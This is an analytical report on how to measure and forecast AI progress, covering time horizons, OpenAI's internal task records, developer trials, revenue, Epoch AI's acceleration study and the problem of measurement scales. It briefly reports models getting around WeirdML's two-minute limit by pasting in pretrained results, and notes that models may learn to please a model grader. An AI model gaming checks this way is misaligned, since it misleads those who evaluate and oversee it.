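### Naming the test and the score in advance

A result like Astra's can tempt people to decide in hindsight that the test was always the right one or that it never was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there wasn't yet enough evidence.

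ARC Prize's statement is consistent with its earlier paper, which defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching or exceeding human efficiency, on average, across all the private games, and didn't say that a model that did so would be AGI. However, Astra meets this standard in one set-up and misses it in the other, so a standard set in advance also needs to specify the set-up.

Committing to a definition of AGI in advance helps little if the definition is vague. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says the consultancy wrote down its criteria in August 2025 and now considers them met. The quoted definition describes software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, but it includes no test or passing score, so Forrester is left to judge its own prediction. Forrester also accuses Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, of changing his standard by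 later citing ten other requirements from a bet. Changing definitions makes a forecaster harder to hold to account, but a bet with listed requirements is also a commitment made in advance.

Adam Khoja, another co-author of the ten-ability paper, made a more useful forecast. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that he gave a 50% chance of a model scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. The researchers thought only continual learning would need a breakthrough, while ordinary research and engineering could fix the rest. A model could reach Khoja's 95% threshold with half of the memory storage points missing, but requiring a minimum score for each ability would fix that.

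His forecast also gives a pace to compare with later results. The total rose by about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Going from 57% in August 2025 to 95% at the end of 2028 would take about 11 points a year, so his even-odds date doesn't require acceleration. At that pace, the best model would score about 71% in November 2026. A much higher score would suggest that progress had sped up, but a model still at zero on memory storage would have the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

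## Tracking results in real work and the economy

An analyst could also track what people get done with AI instead of how it scores on tests. Employers want finished work, and training a model for the whole range of ordinary jobs is harder than training it for one benchmark. The analyst also does not need a theory of which abilities AI lacks, because people will keep doing the jobs that require those abilities.

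In May 2025, two months after METR introduced its time horizons, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI that could do hour-long tasks about half the time had automated so little hour-long work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people were still writing their own.

Part of Ho's answer is that METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks. On OSWorld, a set of simple jobs on a computer screen, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed less than two minutes. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Ho also cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that, measured on chess, computers in the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or days of human work.

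Ho's next reason is reliability. When METR raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%, the best model's horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes. The required odds of success rose fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the horizon shrank fourfold. At 99%, the odds are 99:1, so if the same pattern held, the horizon would shrink about a hundredfold from the original hour, to less than a minute. METR had too little data to check this, and Ho isn't sure how reliable AI needs to be for most jobs.

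Missing context also limits how useful a model is at work. A model could write a good email, but it had no information about what Ho had said to the recipient the week before or which opportunities interested him. Providing that information might mean recording people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. This complicates any measure based on real work, because a company could get much more done by connecting the same model to better records.

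These reasons explain why AI does less at work than its test results suggest, but they don't show that it improves more slowly there. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. Another reader expected slower improvement. If Kwa is right, test results still show how fast AI is improving at real work.

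### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies are a good place to check, because their staff use the newest models and have a strong incentive to make them useful. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at jobs that OpenAI's research staff had given them during ordinary work. An AI classifier judged whether each job had succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain and sorted the rest by how long they would probably take a person.

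OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, extended the record to October. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

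In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used this record and a similar chart from Google to calculate 80% time horizons. They were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then used benchmark scores to estimate what the horizons should have been, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times the real horizon. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too long.

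Some of the 33-fold gap comes from comparing different kinds of human time. METR timed people who were new to each problem, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the material might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the gap could shrink to about threefold. METR's horizons could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

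If the gap is constant, real work will speed up whenever the benchmarks do. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind.

More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind both the AI 2027 scenario and an extrapolation of METR's chart from June to October. If so, Kwa's prediction of similar rates was wrong, at least for this work and these months.

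OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates, treating tasks in the two length ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints).

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
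| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. If the horizon doubles with every five points, it should have risen almost fourfold over the same seven months. The horizon on real work rose somewhat less than that at 50% success and far less at 80%.

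The rough check supports Naam, but much of his conclusion depends on the 80% success rate. The agents improved a lot on long tasks, which can keep a fitted 80% horizon low, as Kwa warned about METR's own estimates. The 80% figures in the table are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

The jobs also changed over time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rose from a fifth of the jobs to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents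 didn't improve. The choice of tasks can also make improvement look smaller than it is, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder jobs.

Naam's figures, if right, show that progress was slower than forecasters projected, but it could still have accelerated. OpenAI's record starts in January 2026, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and Google's chart covers only one period. Naam also complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether real work also sped up at Anthropic, the company with the clearest acceleration on benchmarks.

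### Developers with and without AI

An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time the agent saves. A person may spend an hour checking a job that the agent finished in minutes, or get a lot of help from a failed attempt.

METR tried to measure directly how much time AI saves, in a randomised trial using data from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

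Critics of AI still cite this surprising result, but it applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and warned readers not to rely on them.

| | Central estimate | Confidence interval |
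|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 19% longer with AI | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

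For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each, which saves 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the nine-hour tasks to a trial, the trial will show a saving of 10%, even if it is run perfectly.

Developers who worked with several agents at once also couldn't say how long each job had taken, because they would start another while they waited. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect and that developers likely benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

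As models become more helpful, developers become more reluctant to work without them, so trials with this design miss more of the benefit. A series of such trials could therefore hide an acceleration.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

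METR could repeat this pilot with each new model, and the changes from one model to the next would show whether AI's usefulness was growing faster. But a computer can easily measure how fast a script runs, so we can learn little from the pilot about messier work. It has also produced only one comparison so far, which isn't enough to show acceleration.

### More code, but not many more releases

Someone who decides to track coding at work still has to choose whether to count activity, releases or downloads, because AI's measured effect depends on the choice. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan reports these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

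One explanation is that writing code was never the slowest part of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, then review and test the code. Another is that much of the extra code isn't worth having. If review is the bottleneck, releases could jump once AI becomes good at reviewing, but useless code won't lead to more releases later.

At OpenAI, agents' running time rose 11-fold between May and October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Success rates on the longer tasks only doubled or tripled from March to October. Running time is a poor guide to results, since a researcher can leave 16 agents running and discard most of their work. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown too.

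A more useful figure comes from an OpenAI survey that asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a crude estimate from a hypothetical question, but it is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

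Counting ideas would make AI's contribution look even smaller. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas.

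### Revenue and adoption

Tracking the whole economy requires broader measures. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania treats Naam's chart as a warning about capability graphs and says he prefers market indicators. But market indicators disagree with each other too.

AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that this revenue had more than tripled again, but the figure came from unnamed sources and may be wrong.

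Adoption seems to be rising much more gradually. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

The share of firms using AI can rise slowly while AI companies' revenue grows quickly, because firms that already use AI can spend much more on it. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $1,500 at list prices in September and $2,400 in October, but a survey asking whether the company uses AI would get the same answer in both months. In the national figures, a rise from 18% to 22% means that about 1.2 times as many firms use AI. If AI companies' revenue from businesses tripled over the same period, the average firm using AI would be spending about two and a half times as much.

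Neither series measures capability well. Revenue can rise because a company advertises or takes customers from a rival, and it can fall when competition lowers prices even as the models improve. Adoption figures count a firm that uses a chatbot for newsletters the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. A four-point rise also gives only one rate, so it can't show whether adoption has sped up.

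### The problem of delay

The main objection to economic measures is that they may reveal an acceleration too late. Firms have to buy a new tool, learn to use it and reorganise work around it before it affects their output. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life changed little when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test by holding humanlike conversations.

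Kokotajlo made this objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Some forecasters had defined fast AI progress by how quickly gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, would grow. Kokotajlo argued that what matters is the point after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI, and that this point could come before economic growth speeds up.

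It now seems quite plausible that AI could greatly speed up research at companies with unreleased models while the rest of the economy still uses older ones. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, which would leave little time for a warning to appear in national statistics.

Adoption delays can also distort the apparent rate of progress. Suppose three equally large improvements in AI arrive a year apart, and firms take 24 months to adopt the first, 20 months to adopt the second and 16 months to adopt the third. The effects appear eight months apart, so progress looks one and a half times as fast as it was. Slowing adoption could instead hide a real acceleration.

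Gregory Lewis doubts that any existing score measures AI capability in equal steps, but he considers economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary because their meaning is clear. Everyone can see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, while few people could say whether they should care if a capability index reached 300. He acknowledges that the economic evidence is mixed, since AI companies' revenue has soared while effects on employment remain hard to see.

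Lewis and Kokotajlo can both be right, because an economic measure can be the best way to judge what AI has done but a bad way to anticipate what it is about to do. The delay is also much shorter for some measures of real work than for others. OpenAI published its October success rates in November, and its researchers were already using its newest models, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy didn't affect the figures. A government has to wait for wage data to learn whether AI is lowering wages, but if it wants to act before AI takes over AI research, it would do better to require records like OpenAI's from every leading company. Those records should cover a fixed sample of tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate to AI don't distort the trend.

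## Whether different capabilities sped up together

If every capability had sped up at the same time, it would matter little which one we tracked. To check whether they did, we need several measures that cover the same years and go back far enough to include a slower period. OpenAI's records of real work start in 2026, too late to include one, so most of the usable evidence comes from benchmarks.

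### Epoch AI's four measures

The most careful comparison so far is a study Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index of results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions on tests such as FrontierMath, using much the same method as for the ECI. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, as METR does for its trend line.

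Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
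| Bent line | One line with at most one bend | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | A speed-up that gradually weakens |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at a finite date |

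A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit past scores more closely even if it is wrong about the trend, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. It fitted the curves to models released before a cut-off date, checked their predictions against models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this.

Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 108 and 120. A straight line fitted to those scores predicts about 129 for the fourth year, while a quadratic curve predicts 136. A fourth-year score of 137 would be closer to the quadratic's prediction, and a score of 130 would be closer to the straight line's.

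Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best curve across all three was the reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, however, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held when Epoch AI changed which models it included, such as when it used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models.

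We can't tell from the study whether progress settled at a new, faster pace or is still speeding up, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

Three of the four measures accelerated, but those three overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The ECI includes many mathematics and coding tests, and METR's tasks are mostly software. The ECI also includes WeirdML, according to *WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis by the benchmark's creator. A combined index can therefore accelerate while progress on one of its components stays steady.

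### The link to reasoning models

The timing of these changes only roughly matches the release of reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the ECI's change of pace to April 2024 and finds that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the change in the ECI and a month before the change in METR's measure. The dates of these changes are uncertain, and companies may have trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning before releasing any that visibly reasoned.

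Part of the shared break could also come from the scales, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes on METR's scale is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, we would still want to know how. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computing power for each answer. Extra thinking time might help with almost any difficult problem, including planning a project or editing an essay. Reinforcement learning helps most where the training process can tell a good answer from a bad one, so if it was the main cause, we should expect a narrower acceleration.

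### Why WeirdML might differ

WeirdML has 17 tasks. In each, a model has to write a program that learns from an unfamiliar kind of data. In one task, every example is a set of 512 points, some of which outline a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star while the others are noise. The program has to learn to name the shape. In another, it has to learn to predict the result of beginners' chess games from the list of moves, with the last move sometimes missing.

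The model can submit up to five programs, each running for at most two minutes on a modest graphics processor. After each of the first four, the model receives the program's output and accuracy and can try to improve it. The model is scored on its best submission.

Epoch AI thinks these limits and the lack of outside tools may explain WeirdML's result, since recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The benchmark's creator has since tested an agentic version of WeirdML in which models can explore the data and try out programs before submitting. The usual limits clearly lower scores, since Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4% to 87.9% in the agentic version and GPT-5.5 rose from 84.9% to 88.3%.

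However, the limits could only hide an acceleration if they lowered newer models' scores by more than older models'. That is plausible, because older models were bad at using tools and might gain little from having them. But nobody has shown it, because the agentic version has results for only two recent models. On a few tasks, the models also got around the two-minute limit by training a program beforehand and pasting the result into their submission, although this probably made little difference to their scores.

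Epoch AI's other explanation is the shortage of early data. Most models from before mid-2023 couldn't take in enough text at once to attempt the tasks. This explanation looks stronger when we convert the scores into time horizons, as *WeirdML time horizons* does. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. (Language models estimated how long the tasks would take people, and the benchmark's creator thinks many of their estimates are too high, so the trend is more reliable than the hours.)

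WeirdML's creator saw no bend in the data, but had only a couple of models from before April 2024, too few to tell whether the horizon began growing faster then. If it had doubled every seven months until that date and every four months afterwards, roughly as METR's did, it would have reached about 49 hours by February 2026, fairly close to the estimate of 38 hours. The clearest difference would have been in April 2024, when the horizon would have been about 100 minutes on a steady trend and 65 minutes on one that sped up.

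WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that some abilities didn't speed up. It also shows that steady progress can be fast, since a horizon that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold in a year.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not be general. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI didn't test this possibility.

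Reinforcement learning could easily speed up progress in those skills alone. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard programming problems. The company has it attempt 1,000 problems 100 times each, and software runs the programs to find the roughly 5,000 that work. After training on those successes, the model might solve 10%, which gives the next round twice as many successes to learn from.

If each check takes one second, 100 computers can grade all 100,000 attempts in 17 minutes. If the attempts were essays, an editor who spent ten minutes on each would need about eight years of full-time work to grade them. Companies can use another model as the grader, but it may grade poorly, and the model in training may learn to write what the grader scores highly instead of writing well. For management decisions, it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and even then nobody knows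 what would have happened otherwise.

Some of what a model learns this way could help with other work. For example, a model that learns to check its steps in mathematics might also check its steps in a legal argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says experts disagree about how far these gains will extend beyond mathematics and programming, and that most of the evidence comes from those two fields.

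WeirdML complicates the explanation because a computer grades it too. If progress on it really was steady, being checkable isn't enough to make a skill accelerate, and what companies choose to train on must also matter. By contrast, scores on ARC-AGI-3, which is also checkable, have risen extremely quickly.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Models had horizons of at least 50 minutes in software, mathematics competitions and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer visually were much shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly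 slower than exponential.

The similar growth rates across fields in 2025 are good evidence that rapid progress wasn't confined to METR's own tasks. They are much weaker evidence of acceleration, since they don't show whether each field had sped up. The benchmarks also aren't a fair sample of human work. METR notes that benchmarks tend to be easy to train for, and that people may create them mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

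There is better evidence of a speed-up in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and estimates the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

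The November estimate used fewer models than the February one, so the fall from 8 months to 4.7 isn't a clean comparison of an earlier period with a later one. The February estimate is fairly stable, though, and stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI says it is unclear whether the two newest models belong to a new, faster trend. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the two models' horizons are very uncertain. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

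A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar pattern. It estimated that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). Only three of the models it tested, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out before 2024, so the earlier pace is uncertain.

Progress in cybersecurity probably sped up, but this doesn't answer Epoch AI's concern. Breaking into a system requires many of the same skills as programming, and a computer can usually check whether an attack has worked. To find out whether the acceleration was general, we need evidence from work that differs more from programming.

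### Work that is hard to check

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) compares automated test results with the decisions of project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, on the same AI solutions to real software problems. After METR adjusted for how often maintainers accepted the reference solutions, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. The maintainer-based scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test-based scores.

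This suggests that automated tests overstate progress even within programming, though METR considers the difference in rates only suggestive. The difference also doesn't show whether either rate rose. Maintainers' scores could have improved more slowly than automated scores throughout and still have started improving faster in 2024.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on hard-to-check work. It draws on more than 60,000 ratings of 41 models' work on text-based tasks from across the US economy, including management and community service. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager could use the result without changes. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

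Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That looks faster than coding, but task length has little effect on success in their data. A task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, so a 6.6-point improvement makes the measured task length ten times longer. The success rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 points a year, which is a better guide to how much the models improved.

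These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only checkable skills are improving. They don't show that other skills accelerated, because the reported trend begins in the same quarter as the ECI's change of pace, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The tasks may also favour language models, since the researchers used GPT-4 to select work on which AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Writing a good answer to a management problem is also only a small part of managing people.

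A longer version of the same study could largely settle the question. Researchers would give a fixed set of tasks to models from 2022, 2024 and 2026, and the same experienced workers would rate all the results without knowing which model produced them. Using the same raters would keep rising expectations from making the newer models look worse. About 1,500 ratings per model, the average in the existing study, would probably be enough to detect a large change. If the success rate rose by 10 percentage points in the first two years and 20 in the next two, the extra 10 points would exceed the margin of error, about six points if the ratings were independent.

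Research judgement would need a different test. Researchers could show models the proposals for pairs of experiments that a laboratory has run but not published, and ask which experiment in each pair gave the more useful result. Specialists would judge usefulness before seeing the models' choices. Because the results are unpublished, the answers would not be in the training data, and the same pairs would work for old and new models.

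Either study would be easier to do soon, while people can still run the older models. WeirdML's creator has already had to leave out Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra because it is no longer available to outside developers.

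## Whether the scales can show acceleration

Even if a longer study of job tasks found that models' success rate had started rising faster, their ability might not have been improving any faster, because the later percentage points could have been easier to gain than the earlier ones.

Gregory Lewis thinks every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), he argues that the data can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better. If he is right, these measures can't show whether AI capability is speeding up.

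### Why a rate needs equal steps

Lewis's argument has four parts:

1. Anyone who says progress has sped up is comparing two gaps: how much models improved in one period, and how much they improved in another period of the same length.
2. Comparing gaps requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is one, since warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees is the same change in temperature as warming it from 15 to 20.
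3. Test scores put models in order, but nothing guarantees that the steps between scores are equal.
4. Even an interval scale of test performance would not be an interval scale of the ability behind it.

A scale without equal steps can make steady change look like acceleration. If a thermometer's tube narrows halfway up, for example, each degree of warming pushes the liquid further in the top half than in the bottom half. The thermometer will still rank a hot day above a cold one. But if someone warms a pan of water steadily, the liquid in the tube will climb faster once it reaches the narrow part, and anyone who trusts the markings will think the water is heating up faster.

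Mathematics tests can mislead in the same way. A pupil who scores 4, 6 and 7 out of 10 in successive years seems to be slowing down. If the teacher had replaced two questions that the pupil got right every year with two that the pupil could solve only in the third year, the scores would have been 2, 4 and 7, and the pupil would seem to be speeding up. Both tests correctly show that the pupil improved every year.

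Even a perfectly designed test would face the problem described in the fourth part, because the same ten-point gain can be trivial or enormous depending on what we want the AI to do. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, where an error rate of 1% may be as useless as one of 10%, so almost all the value lies in removing the last few errors. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could change the world, and raising it further would matter less.

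Some measures don't have these problems. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because "fast" means roughly what the stopwatch measures. Chess ratings nearly avoid them too. A lead of 100 points gives a player about a 64% chance of winning, whether the opponent is a beginner or a master, and winning is most of what we mean by being good at chess.

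A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same subject, proposed rating AI models like chess players by treating each benchmark as a set of contests between them. A given gap in ratings would then always mean the same odds that the higher-rated model outscores the other. But a model could outscore its rival 99.9% of the time while being only slightly better at coding, just as a runner could win every race by a tenth of a second.

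### Points on Epoch AI's index

The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and benchmark scores. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% is one unit of capability under the logistic curve, and so is a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve would space the same models differently.

Ho and colleagues tried one alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted their data about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Yet the two can disagree about acceleration. Here is what each would infer from three invented models, released a year apart, that score 50%, 75% and 95% on one benchmark:

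| Assumed curve | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 points | 20 points | Slowing down |
| Logistic | 1.1 units | 1.8 units | Speeding up |

The curves differ most at very low and very high scores on a benchmark, and an index built from many benchmarks usually includes some on which a given model scores in the middle. Lewis therefore considers this a fairly minor problem for the ECI. It could change the gap between two similar models but probably not the broad shape of the trend.

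He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. Suppose we stretched the index so that all gaps above 140 doubled. The models' ranking would stay the same, but a benchmark whose scores rise on both sides of 140 would now have a lopsided curve, steep below that point and shallow above it. Epoch AI's formula doesn't allow lopsided curves, so it rules out the stretched index. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the stretched index would fit just as well, and so would any other index that keeps the models in the same order.

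The top score rose about twice as fast after the bend in 2024, so for distortion in the scale to explain all of the bend, a later point would have to represent only about half as much ability as an earlier one. School testing has a similar problem. Researchers sometimes join tests for different ages into a single scale, and Lewis notes that children's progress can then appear to speed up or slow down depending on the method. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

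### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

METR's time horizon uses a unit, the hour, that is the same length everywhere on the scale, but that may not be enough to avoid the problem. Lewis shows that the horizon closely follows the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, doubling with roughly every additional 6 percentage points.

A comment on *How to game the METR plot* helps explain why. If a test has equal numbers of tasks in each doubling of length, we can get almost the same 50% horizon without fitting a curve. We sort the tasks from shortest to longest, and if a model solves 60% of them, its horizon is about the length of the task 60% of the way through the list. There are about 16 doublings between one second and 16 hours, so each would contain about 6% of the tasks. If successive models solved another 6 percentage points of the tasks every six months, the horizon would double every six months.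 The same progress would be a straight line on a chart of the share of tasks solved and an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon in hours.

METR estimates a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 290 | 426 |
| Doublings | 6.4 | 1.3 |
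| Share of tasks, at 6 points per doubling | about 38 points | about 8 points |

Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but measured in doublings it was about a fifth of the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks capability can't be proportional to minutes, because nobody would seriously claim that a minor version of Claude was a bigger advance than everything from Alan Turing to reasoning models.

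Opus 4.6 was above trend, and METR's estimate for it is very uncertain, but any exponential trend gives the same result. If a horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months always add more minutes than all of previous history. A savings account that keeps doubling also gains more in its last doubling than in its whole past, and the money is real. The result is absurd only if we treat minutes as amounts of ability.

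Lewis suggests that the exponential growth of the horizon may reflect people more than AI. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to grow exponentially. He could recall an answer from the times tables much faster than a child could work it out, but he might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. We wouldn't usually say that the student is thousands of times more able. Research on test-taking supports him, finding that differences in ability tend to multiply or divide the time people take. If this is right, each equal step in ability would roughly double the horizon, so exponential growth in the horizon would mean steady progress in ability.

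### Whether the tests caused the bend in 2024

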